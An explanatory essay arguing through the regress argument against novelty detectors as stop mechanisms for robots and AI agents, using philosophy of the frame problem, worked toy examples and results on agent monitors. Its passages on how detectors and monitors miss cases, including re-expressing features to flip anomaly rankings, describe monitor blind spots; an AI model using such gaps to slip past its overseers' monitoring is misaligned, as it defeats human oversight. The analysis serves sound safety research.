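# The regress argument against novelty detectors as a way to stop AI systems in unforeseen situations

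## What is a novelty detector, and why use one when stop conditions cannot all be listed?

A novelty detector scores how far a case departs from a baseline, its model of what is normal, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Banks use such detectors on card payments, and factories use them on machinery. Some AI safety researchers propose stopping a system whenever its situation looks new, because designers cannot list in advance all the stop conditions, meaning the circumstances in which the system should halt or hand over to a person. The regress argument against this proposal is that a detector itself needs a standard for what is normal and what matters, and that supplying this standard is the same problem the designers hoped to avoid.

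### A list, and an event outside it

The designers of a robot that delivers restaurant meals along pavements might give it five stop conditions: an obstacle within a metre, a red signal at a crossing, a low battery, a lost connection, and a wheel that no longer turns. Each condition is on the list because somebody anticipated that problem.

On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash robot on its way to deliver food wandered into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, where officers were investigating a possible weapons incident (KYMA, *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation*, 2026). According to Prada (2026), in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, video shows the robot trying to roll through the secured area while officers repeatedly ordered it to turn around. It did not leave even when they set off a flashbang, and DoorDash had to send a technician, who took it away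 in a truck. The episode illustrates the kind of event that the five conditions above leave out, though it does not prove that DoorDash's own rules failed to cover it, since the company said afterwards that the robot had behaved as designed by stopping and waiting.

The designers can add "police cordon" to the list, but the next surprise will be something else, such as wet cement, a gas leak or a funeral procession. Software agents have the same problem, because a rule that an agent must ask before deleting files does not cover overwriting them with blanks.

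### The qualification problem and the frame problem

The computer scientist John McCarthy described this difficulty in *Circumscription* (1980), long before delivery robots, and called it the qualification problem. A full statement of the conditions under which an action succeeds would need an impractical number of qualifications. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of further requirements, and each one makes the rule harder to use. In the section *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy imagines an "inventive dunce" who meets every solution to a river-crossing puzzle with a new obstacle, first a leak, then missing oars, then a sea monster that swallows the boat. Listing stop conditions is the same problem, since every failed qualification is a reason not to set out. McCarthy's remedy was to write that a boat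 can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then to conjecture that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. This replaces the list with one open clause, but the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

The frame problem began as a puzzle about logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains with two formulae. After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c. After Move(x, p), object x has position p. Suppose A is a red object in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Classical logic lets us conclude that A is in the garden but not that A is blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious repair is to add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action doesn't change, such as one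 stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With M actions and N properties this takes almost M × N axioms, so a small world of 100 actions and 500 properties would need close to 50,000. Researchers instead wanted a single default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Ordinary logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions. The logics that can express one had problems of their own for years, but this narrow form of the frame problem is now more or less solved.

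Philosophers gave the name "frame problem" to the wider question of how a system can take account of what is relevant without examining everything that is not. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. The robot must update its record of where the cup is, but not its records of the room temperature or the colour of the tea-pot. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it must update the spoon's location too. A machine with anything like a person's stock of knowledge could not check every stored fact after every movement, so it would have to check only the relevant ones. Which facts are relevant depends on context. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now bare. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that trying to define contexts by rules led to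 an infinite regress, and the regress argument applies the same worry to novelty detectors.

### The case for one general rule

The proposal is to replace the endless list of stop conditions with a single instruction: stop when the situation looks unlike anything known. The best argument for it is that normal cases are easier to collect than abnormal ones. Nobody can collect examples of every way a delivery can go wrong, but a company with a fleet of delivery robots collects examples of ordinary deliveries every day. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) state the underlying assumption precisely in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of a case x under the true law of normal behaviour. The anomalies are the cases with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold low enough that normal behaviour seldom produces such cases. Methods of this family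 assume that the cases with density above τ fill a small, bounded region, while the anomalies need not be bounded. A designer who can describe the small region therefore does not need to describe the anomalies.

A novelty detector can also be useful without being perfect. A designer can keep the list of stop conditions and add a detector to catch some of the situations the list omits, which is an improvement as long as unnecessary stops do little harm.

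Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that a hard-coded rule works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, as with a robot helicopter that climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. They thought it unlikely that anyone could hard-code against every failure of a learning agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. In a separate discussion of unfamiliar inputs, their running example was an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They called for models that detect when they are performing badly and respond by acting conservatively or asking for human input, and they named anomaly detection among the relevant fields.

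Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, has made this point for years under the heading of "open worlds". Conventional safety engineering, as Dietterich (2024) describes it in *AI in Open Worlds*, lists the known hazards, puts a margin of safety around each and then optimises the system within those margins. The resulting system is fragile against anything not on the list, such as a new disease in a chest X-ray or a new kind of one-wheeled electric board on the road. His own group trained an image classifier to recognise 54 kinds of freshwater invertebrate, with about 90% accuracy, to help judge the health of streams. But the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and nets also bring up leaves and trash, all of which the classifier would label as one of its 54 kinds. In 2011 the group estimated that, when it tried to detect novel items,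 it would mistake about 20% of them for known kinds and about 20% of known kinds for novel ones. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first addressing novel classes.

Researchers still propose novelty detectors as a safety measure, for robots and now for agents built on language models. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat detection as crucial to the safety of highly autonomous machines because developers cannot eliminate or even anticipate all unknown events. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, make a detector of novel inputs the first layer of a monitor for AI agents, with a human operator who decides whether to trigger a fallback. They concede that an alarm alone does not reveal what a novel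 input will lead to, so they add a second layer to expose the agent's internal workings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that monitors built from fixed rules can carry formal guarantees but cover new kinds of failure poorly. It recommends that researchers test live signals, including anomaly scores, as warnings.

### The parts of a detector

Every such detector has features, a baseline, a score and a threshold, and it needs a response to be useful. A toy version for the delivery robot illustrates these parts.

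Suppose the robot describes each street with two features, noise and crowding, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Its baseline is three past trips, at (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4). A simple score, which Dietterich's talk also starts from, is the distance from the new case to the nearest baseline case, A(x) = min d(x, x′) over all x′ in the baseline. A quiet street at (3, 3) scores 1, a street market at (5, 7) scores about 3.2, and a police operation with a flashbang at (9, 4) scores 5. With the threshold at 4, the robot raises an alarm for the police operation but not for the market. If the noise feature were removed, the police operation would score 0, because one of the past trips was exactly as crowded.

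Real detectors have the same parts on a larger scale. The features may be a thousand or more numbers from the last layers of a neural network, and the baseline may be a large collection of examples or a probability distribution fitted to them. Some methods score an input by its average distance to several neighbours. Others give the system a task that it should fail when the input is strange. Dietterich recounts an example from the early 1990s, in which the self-driving van NavLab had a network that predicted both the steering angle and the camera image itself. A poor copy of the image was a sign not to trust the steering. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that two pictures can be close together in raw pixels and far apart in learned features, so somebody has to choose the space and the distance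 measure as well as the threshold.

The response to an alarm is the part of a novelty detector that gets the least attention, and stopping is not always safe. On 15 January 2026 a delivery robot from Coco Robotics reportedly stalled on railway tracks in Miami for about 15 minutes until a train destroyed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). The company blamed a rare hardware failure, so no detector was at fault, but a robot that halted there on an alarm would also have been hit. The Chandler robot did stop, by DoorDash's account, and the problem was where it stopped. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot carrying a heavy box cannot simply stop, and that in an emergency there may be no time to ask a person. Hodge and colleagues mention human intervention and safe fallback mechanisms as possible responses. A delivery robot's fallback might be to retrace its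 route to the last street it recognized, which takes more engineering than cutting the motors.

The literature has several words for what a detector finds. Ruff and colleagues distinguish three of them with an example in which the normal cases are cats. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different process; a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier; and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, a sign that what is normal has changed. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different source than the training data, typically for a classifier trained on several classes. In practice authors use the words interchangeably, and Ruff and colleagues drop their own distinction because the methods are essentially the same. These definitions do not cover whether the system should stop.

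### False alarms, misses and the threshold

For a system that has to decide whether to stop, a false alarm is an alarm in a case that did not call for stopping, and a miss is a case that called for stopping but raised no alarm. In a hypothetical set of fourteen trips by the delivery robot, ten did not call for a stop, and scored 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 8. The other four did, and scored 3, 6, 7 and 9.

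| Alarm when the score exceeds | False alarms (of 10) | Misses (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 3 |

A lower threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both, because the harmless trip with a score of 8 scored higher than three of the four trips that needed a stop. Only a better score, which usually means better features or a better baseline, would change that.

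Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random novel case higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Treating the four trips that called for a stop as the novel cases and the ten harmless trips as the normal ones gives 4 × 10 = 40 pairs. The trip with score 9 outscores all ten harmless trips, those with 7 and 6 outscore nine each, and the one with 3 outscores seven. The AUROC is therefore 35/40, or 0.875. Because it depends only on the ranking, it doesn't show where to put the threshold or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It also doesn't reflect how rare the dangerous cases are, which largely determines how many alarms are false. Hodge and colleagues therefore want safety requirements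 to specify a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, since "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no specific target.

Results from an actual monitor show the same trade-off. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a system that watches AI agents step by step and tries to predict a safety violation before it occurs. It is not a novelty detector, but it also raises an alarm above a threshold. On 72 recorded runs, it caught 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation (94.7%) and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe ones (11.8%). Low thresholds caused many false alarms and high ones missed violations, while thresholds around 0.4 to 0.5 gave a favourable balance. A monitor that matched each step against a fixed set of keywords caught only 44.7% of the violations, but this is limited evidence against lists because the problem was mostly timing. The keyword monitor could react only at the step where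 the agent invoked a dangerous tool, which was often too late.

Published scores for novelty detectors themselves vary widely. Dietterich reports a test on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, with 80 classes treated as known and 20 as novel. Two classic distance-based methods, applied to a neural network's internal features, reached AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. A method that uses the classifier's highest raw class score, and treats a low value as a sign of novelty, reached 0.72. With more careful training of the classifier, and on other image collections, the same method scores between 0.73 and 0.91. These tests count an alarm as correct when the picture belongs to a class that was absent from training, whereas the operator of a delivery robot would count it as correct when the robot had reason to stop. If the robot raised an alarm at a street market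 it had never seen before, but had no reason to stop there, the alarm would be correct by the tests' standard and false by the operator's.

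## What does the regress argument claim?

The regress argument claims that somebody must work out which differences matter before a novelty detector can tell a street that is merely new from one where the system should stop. A second detector monitoring the first would need the same preparation, and so would a third.

The regress argument combines arguments from three philosophers, Hubert Dreyfus, Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor. They were asking how a machine or a mind that plans and interprets could apply the right knowledge. They were not writing about novelty detectors, so some of their arguments have to be adapted.

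### Contexts inside contexts

Dreyfus (1972) argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that a fact's relevance depends on what somebody is trying to do, so any fact could be relevant in some situation. For example, the weight of a chess piece has no bearing on where to move it, but it can matter to a company that makes chess sets.

Dreyfus's longer example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. Dreyfus allowed that a program that looked only at these might do fairly well, possibly better than an average human tipster. But the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes, added the case of a jockey whose mother died the day before. A program could well contain the fact that people often do less than their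 best after a death in the family, but nobody would have thought to file it under horse racing. If the program instead retrieved everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it would include irrelevant facts, such as those about centaurs.

Dreyfus concluded that a program that examines every possibly relevant fact will never finish, and that one that excludes some facts in advance will sometimes do worse than a person with the same information. Choosing facts at random doesn't help, because the program would first need a list of the possibilities or a routine for exploring them. He made an exception for completely defined systems such as chess, where a finite number of concepts determines every possible combination.

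The regress appears when designers try to use context to determine what is relevant. Whether a knife matters, and how, depends on whether the scene is domestic, medical or a fight. In a domestic scene a knife usually suggests a meal, and a program that knew this could interpret remarks around the table as being about food rather than violence. But the program must first recognise that the scene is domestic. It can do so only from features of the scene, and it needs some way to tell which features are relevant. If it uses a broader context to pick them out, it must first recognise that context, which requires a still broader one, and so on. This is Dreyfus's regress of contexts, an idea with a long history in his work. The contents page of his earlier report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, already lists threats of "infinite progression", "infinite regress"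 and "circularity".

Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, proposed a method that seemed to avoid the difficulty. Programmers would write descriptions, or "frames", of typical situations such as going to a birthday party, and each frame would list the features and default assumptions that normally matter there. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls replying that a program has to identify its situation as a party before it can use the party frame, so it needs another frame for recognising parties, and then something to select that frame. Dreyfus took this regress as a sign that something was seriously wrong with the whole approach. He thought people don't face it because they are always already in a situation that their needs and purposes have organised.

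Like a frame, a detector's baseline is a stored description of the normal case, and it is useful only if it is the right one for the situation. Suppose a delivery robot's baseline describes ordinary deliveries, and a technician wheels the robot through a depot for repairs. Nearly everything there departs from the baseline, though nothing warrants an alarm. The designers can give the robot a second baseline for depots, but then something has to recognise that the robot is in a depot.

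### The robot that was busy ignoring things

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

The designers build a successor, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers therefore build a third robot, R2D1, that tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing until the bomb goes off. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands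 of implications, and that it puts each irrelevant one on a list as soon as it finds it.

R2D1's tags may all be correct, but it fails because it has to examine every implication to discard it. Dennett concluded that a designer needs a system that really does ignore most of what it knows and works with a well-chosen part, without going through everything to choose that part. He quotes Minsky on a similar problem in logic, where a program given axioms about relevance still derives useless theorems, along with further theorems about their irrelevance.

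A detector that recorded every difference between today's street and all past streets, and then checked whether each one was important, would be in R2D1's position. Its designers avoid this by choosing beforehand which features it will score. The time pressure in Dennett's story then matters less, since a computer can score a thousand features very quickly. The designers' harder task is deciding which features to include before the robot sets out.

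Dennett also came close to discussing novelty detection in a passage about a robot that makes midnight snacks. Its designers would want it to be "surprised" if the mayonnaise were concrete or if somebody had glued the beer glass to the shelf. But a system can be surprised only if it expected something else, and expecting the right thing requires having and using a great deal of information about the world. Perfect statistics would not be enough either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every detectable effect of its actions: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to pick out the probability about the bomb from all the others. Novelty detectors have the same problem, because even a flawless baseline would give only the probability of each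 departure from normal, and an improbable noise from the wheels may matter less than a more probable event involving the bomb.

### Fodor's sorting problem

Fodor's contribution comes from a dispute about the human mind. Some evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind consists wholly or largely of modules, specialised devices that each handle one kind of problem. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor objected that something has to decide which module receives which case. He called this the input problem. Clarke sets out the steps of the argument in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*.

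Suppose a mind has only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares. Each switches on when it receives a representation with the right tag, so something must attach the tags first. If a single mechanism takes in every representation and attaches both kinds of tag, it is less specialised than either module, and the mind no longer consists only of specialised mechanisms. If each kind of tag has its own mechanism with a restricted range of inputs, something must direct the right representations to each mechanism, and the same choice comes up again. At every level, the theorist must either accept a more general mechanism or add another level.

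The senses could perhaps do the sorting for triangles and squares, since shape is visible. Fodor thought it most implausible that they could do so for the module that evolutionary psychologists cite most often, which is supposed to detect cheating in social exchanges. Before the module can look for a cheat, something has to work out from subtle cues that people are making an exchange, and no colour or shape distinguishes exchanges from other encounters.

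According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Barrett answered the objection in 2005 by arguing that modules could pick their own cases out of a shared pool, as an enzyme binds only the molecules that fit it, and so would need no central sorter. *On the input problem for massive modularity* argues that Fodor failed to show that a wholly modular mind is incoherent, but did identify a real empirical problem that every theory of the mind faces.

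Applied to novelty detectors, Fodor's argument implies that designers must choose between a component with general understanding and another level of narrow detectors. Suppose a company gives its robots one detector for pavements, another for crossings and a third for loading bays. Something has to decide what sort of place the robot is in. If the company adds narrow detectors to make that decision, something has to choose among those too. If it instead uses a component with a general understanding of places and what matters in them, no further level is needed, but then the designers could simply use that component to decide whether the robot should stop.

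### The argument in five premises

Put together and applied to novelty detectors, the argument has five premises.

1. A novelty detector needs a baseline.
2. A baseline needs a choice of relevant features, and the detector cannot register any difference that the features leave out.
3. In open-ended situations, nobody can fix that choice in advance.
4. A second detector that checks the choice needs a baseline of its own, and so another choice of features.
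5. A detector whose features do not follow relevance either floods people with false alarms or misses cases that called for a stop.

Premise 1, Dennett's remark about surprise, is hard to deny because a detector measures departure, which requires something to depart from. Premise 2 is nearly as hard to deny if it means only that designers should choose features relevant to stopping. For example, a robot missed the police operation once its noise feature was gone. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anything counts as novel without a prior view of what is relevant, but the premise does not depend on this stronger claim.

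The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which rests on the claim, made by both Dreyfus and Fodor, that there are no limits in advance on what might turn out to be relevant. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus grants that a programmer can write down a hierarchy of contexts, using an ordinary person's sense of what generally matters. But he adds that in some situations any fact may become important, so a program as flexible as a person would need everything the programmer takes for granted in being human. A designer might answer that people overlook things too, and that a machine needs only some sensible limit on what it considers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that human fallibility may excuse having a limit but does not tell anyone where to put it.

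The premise applies only to open-ended situations. It is false of chess, by Dreyfus's own account, and it may be false of an automated warehouse where the shelves stay in the same places. AI programmers of the 1960s and early 1970s worked in what they called micro-worlds, artificial settings with a few features that the programmers had fixed in advance. Dreyfus accepted that the programs succeeded there but objected that nobody managed to extend the techniques to everyday life.

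Premise 4 applies the regress of contexts, and Fodor's extra levels, to detectors. Under this premise, a second detector cannot certify the first without relying on a choice that nobody has certified. The second detector may still help, since two detectors with different features may catch more together than either does alone.

Premise 5 alters Dreyfus's dilemma. He worried that a program that considered too much would never finish its calculations. A detector always finishes, but if it considers too much, it raises unnecessary alarms. If it considers too little, the problem is much the same as in Dreyfus: it leaves out a fact that turns out to be decisive. Premise 5 is therefore an empirical claim, unlike Dreyfus's version, and can't be settled by reasoning about horse races.

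### Wet cement, at two levels

The toy delivery robot shows how the premises work together. It scores streets by noise and crowding and raises an alarm when the score is above 4. One morning a crew lays fresh cement on a quiet stretch of pavement at (3, 3). The score is 1, so no alarm sounds, and the robot rolls into the cement.

The designers add a third feature, the shine of the ground, also scored from 0 to 10. The three past trips were in dry weather, with shine values of 1, 1 and 2, so they become (2, 3, 1), (3, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 2). Wet cement has a shine of 8, so the current trip is (3, 3, 8). The nearest past trip is now (4, 4, 2), at a distance of √(1 + 1 + 36), or about 6.2, and the detector raises an alarm.

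When it rains, an ordinary quiet street is also at (3, 3, 8), so it also scores 6.2 and the robot stops on every block. The designers add a rainy trip to the baseline. This ends the needless stops, but wet cement now scores 0, so the robot no longer stops for it. Moving the threshold won't help, because the harmless street and the cement have identical scores. Shine is relevant in dry weather but mostly irrelevant in wet weather, and the detector lacks that context.

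The designers return to the dry-weather baseline and build a second detector to supply that context. It checks whether the first detector's features suit the day by looking for drops of water on the camera lens. Its own baseline is a set of dry lenses. When it detects enough drops, the robot leaves shine out of the score.

This works for a week. Then, on a sunny morning, the cement crew hoses down its tools and sprays the passing robot. The second detector registers a wet lens, so the robot ignores shine and rolls into the cement again. The next day a shower ends at noon. The lens dries in a few minutes, but the pavement takes an hour. Until then, the second detector detects no water and the first raises an alarm at every puddle. Drops on the lens usually go with a wet street, but whether they do on a given day depends on hoses, drying times, and other facts the designers did not think of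 when they chose the feature. A third detector to check whether the water is rain would need features for telling rain from other water.

An engineer could object that the robot should just download the weather report and measure how wet the ground is. That would deal with both incidents. A defender of the regress argument would reply that cement was only an example and that the next problem will involve something other than the weather. The argument then depends on premise 3. If the robot worked indoors on a single floor, two levels might be enough.

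### An endless regress, a relocated problem or a practical dilemma

People who accept the five premises may still draw different conclusions. The table lists three, which differ in strength and in how they can fail.

| Conclusion | What it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Endless regress: each detector needs another above it, without end | Premises 1 to 4, and the assumption that only another detector can supply the features | Any other source of suitable features |
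| Relocation: the problem moves from choosing stop conditions to choosing features | Premises 1 to 3 | A choice of features, made in advance, that holds up in open-ended situations |
| Practical dilemma: too many false alarms or too many misses | Premises 1, 2 and 5, and a weak form of 3 | Detectors that keep both low enough in use |

The endless regress is the strongest of these claims and the easiest to attack. Premises 1 to 4 show that adding a detector does not solve the problem. To show that nothing can solve it, the argument must also assume that features can come only from a further detector. In practice they usually come from an engineer's judgement, which is not another detector. The conclusion would also be false without its restriction to open-ended situations, since banks run detectors on card payments without needing an infinite number of them.

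The relocation conclusion still holds if an engineer ends the regress. If the features are good because the engineer has a sense of what matters on a pavement, then the detector depends on that sense and covers only what the engineer foresaw when choosing them. This conclusion doesn't require a second detector, so its row omits premise 4. It has the same structure as Fodor's choice, with the engineer as the generalist.

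Moving the problem from listing stop conditions to choosing features may still make it smaller. A single microphone can register a flashbang, a gas explosion and a falling scaffold, even if the designers thought of none of them and knew only that loud noises tend to go with trouble. If premises 1 to 3 are true, designers who use novelty detection still have to judge what is relevant, but the premises don't rule out that it helps them get more out of a limited amount of judgement.

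The practical dilemma is the weakest philosophical claim, but it is the one that matters to an operator. It requires only that people choose features imperfectly often enough to matter, not that a good choice be impossible. The severity of the problem also varies. One alarm a month may be tolerable when forty a day are not, and a missed detection that ruins a tray of noodles is less serious than one that kills someone. Measurements can therefore settle whether the dilemma is a problem in a particular case, though they can't settle whether a regress has an end.

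The practical dilemma and the endless regress are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. Even if philosophers agreed that the regress stops at human purposes, a detector could still raise an alarm at every puddle. A detector with crude features could also work well on most days even if the regress never stops, just as Dreyfus's racing program might outdo the average tipster until the day the jockey quarrelled with the owner.

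## Can anything be called novel without a prior view of what is relevant?

No trip is definitely the least like the rest until something settles which similarities count, and how much. So a designer who doesn't know which features matter can't avoid the choice by having the robot record everything it can about each trip and the detector raise an alarm at whichever trip is least like the rest. If this worked, a baseline would not need a choice of relevant features, and the second premise of the regress argument would be false.

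### Counting what things have in common

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) rejected the obvious definitions of similarity. Sharing some property isn't enough to make two things similar, since any two things do, and if they had to share every property, no two things would be similar. Goodman argued that we can't measure similarity by counting shared properties either, because every pair of things shares exactly the same number.

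Philosophers call this the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The proof for three objects can use three of the delivery robot's trips: A and B along quiet streets, and P into a police operation. For counting, a predicate is the set of trips it is true of. Each trip is either in the set or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates. The descriptions below are only examples.

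| Predicate | A | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| took place on the Moon | no | no | no |
| was the first trip of the week | yes | no | no |
| passed a bakery | no | yes | no |
| included a flashbang | no | no | yes |
| was quiet | yes | yes | no |
| took place on a Tuesday | yes | no | yes |
| began after noon | no | yes | yes |
| involved a delivery robot | yes | yes | yes |

A and B share two predicates, being quiet and involving a robot. A and P also share two, happening on a Tuesday and involving a robot, and B and P share happening in the afternoon and involving a robot. Counting differences doesn't help either, because each pair differs on exactly four predicates. By this method, the police operation is no more unusual than either quiet street.

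Adding more trips doesn't help, because every pair still shares the same number of predicates. With n trips, that number is 2ⁿ⁻², since a shared predicate must include both trips in the pair and may include or exclude each of the others. With fourteen trips, each pair shares 4,096. One might object that real properties are finer than sets, since two different descriptions can fit the same trips, but Goodman thought such properties too hard to identify, let alone count.

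One remedy is to give some predicates more weight than others, but then the choice of weights determines which case is the odd one out. If "was quiet" counts for 10 and every other predicate for 1, A and B score 11, the other two pairs score 2, and the police operation, P, is the odd one out. If "took place on a Tuesday" counts for 10 instead, A and P score 11, and the odd one out is B, an ordinary quiet street.

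Goodman considered weighting properties by importance but objected that importance is "a highly volatile matter", because it changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. In another of his examples, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds something bright red, so the red one looks like the exception. The red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye, and the colourless ones are plain water and hydrochloric acid. For a thirsty person, the acid is the exception. A detector that scored drinks by colour would raise a false alarm at the dyed water and miss the acid.

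This supports the second premise, but not quite in its strongest form. The theorem shows that a detector needs a selection or weighting of properties, but not that anyone must have thought about relevance when choosing it. An engineer could use only the readings from the three cheapest sensors, and the detector would still rank trips from ordinary to strange. The strangest trip would be novel with respect to those sensors, but the engineer would have no reason to expect that it called for a stop.

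### Fridgeons

A designer might try counting changes instead of similarities, and stop the robot when an unusually large part of its surroundings has changed. Fodor invented a predicate, "fridgeon", that poses a problem for this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's refrigerator is switched on at that time. Switching on the refrigerator therefore turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon.

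Fodor was attacking the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged, which AI researchers had used to justify their default rule for the narrow frame problem. Some actions, such as setting off a bomb, do change most things nearby. The fridgeon example raises a deeper problem, because whether most properties stay the same depends on which properties are counted. Logic doesn't settle which ones to count, since a logician can represent the refrigerator's effect on fridgeons concisely. Fridgeons clearly shouldn't count, but Fodor wanted to know what principle excludes them.

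Something like fridgeons could get into a robot's database by accident. Suppose a company has 500 robots, and each robot's record includes a field for whether the head-office server is online. When the server restarts, 500 records change at once. A detector that counts changed fields across the fleet would treat the restart as a bigger event than a gas explosion that changed the readings of three robots.

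The encyclopedia compares fridgeons with Goodman's older puzzle about "grue", a word that applies to green things before some date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". A baseline has the same weakness. If all the robot's past streets were quiet, they also all fit the description "quiet until the end of this year and loud afterwards". On 1 January, a detector with that description as its baseline would classify a loud street as normal and a quiet one as novel. Satosi Watanabe, the physicist behind the ugly duckling theorem, saw the grue and ugly duckling puzzles as one, and in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) he proved a general theorem that covers both.

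### The least likely case depends on the units

Engineers may reply that few detectors count predicates and that many instead estimate probabilities, which seem to be facts about the world rather than matters of interest. But for continuous measurements, these detectors compare probability densities, which are probabilities per unit, such as per metre, per decibel or per cubic metre. Changing the unit can therefore change which case is least likely.

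Suppose a robot sorts cube-shaped parcels with edges of up to one metre, and the density of the edge length x is p(x) = 2x, so small parcels are rare and large ones common. A second robot sorts the same parcels but records the volume, v = x³. Converting a density to a new measurement means dividing it by the rate at which the new measurement changes with the old one. Here that rate is 3x², so the density of a parcel by volume is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x). A third robot records the area of one face, x², which changes at the rate 2x, so the density by face area is 2x/(2x) = 1 for every parcel.

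| Edge of parcel | Density by edge | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 m | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

All three robots have perfect knowledge of the same parcels, but the one that records edges and the one that records volumes rank them in opposite orders. If each robot raises an alarm and stops at the least likely 5%, the one that records edges stops for cubes smaller than about 22 cm, and the one that records volumes stops for cubes larger than about 97 cm. The robot that records areas has no reason to stop at one parcel rather than another.

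The reversal happens because measuring by volume stretches the top of the scale. Parcels with edges from 0.9 to 1 metre make up 19% of the total. They occupy a tenth of the range of edges but over a quarter of the range of volumes, so their probability is spread more thinly over volumes. The 19% is the same for all three robots because the probability of a range of cases doesn't depend on the units, but somebody still has to decide which range to ask about.

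Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that this problem is general. Researchers had found that models trained on one collection of pictures failed to flag pictures from a quite different collection as outliers, and many blamed inaccurate estimates of the density. Le Lan and Dinh started from the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's result should not change when somebody re-expresses the measurements without losing information. For example, whether a robot's detector flags a parcel should not depend on whether the robot records the parcel's edge or its volume. Detectors that score by density violate this principle even when their density estimates are exact.

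They also showed that a lossless change of measurement can produce any ranking given by a continuous score that never falls below some positive number, even a ranking in exactly the wrong order. Let s(x) be such a score. With one variable, define a new measurement z that changes with x at the rate p(x)/s(x). By the conversion rule, the density of z is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). With several variables, it is enough to change one of them in this way.

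Le Lan and Dinh proved that requiring the features to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't prevent this when there are two or more variables. For any two points, one normal and one anomalous, some re-expression swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. It works like turning a small disc in the middle of a uniformly patterned carpet so that the two points change places but the carpet looks the same.

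These constructions are deliberately awkward, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely design features to confuse a detector. But features often result from decisions made without anomalies in mind, such as how a manufacturer tuned a camera. In one example using ordinary colour values, they generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with about one in a thousand white and about one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. A perfect density model gives the white pixels about the same density as the black ones, because the white pixels are packed into a region a thousand times smaller. It flags only the dark grey pixels. These are the rarest, so the model isn't exactly wrong, but it misses the white pixels, which a person would point to.

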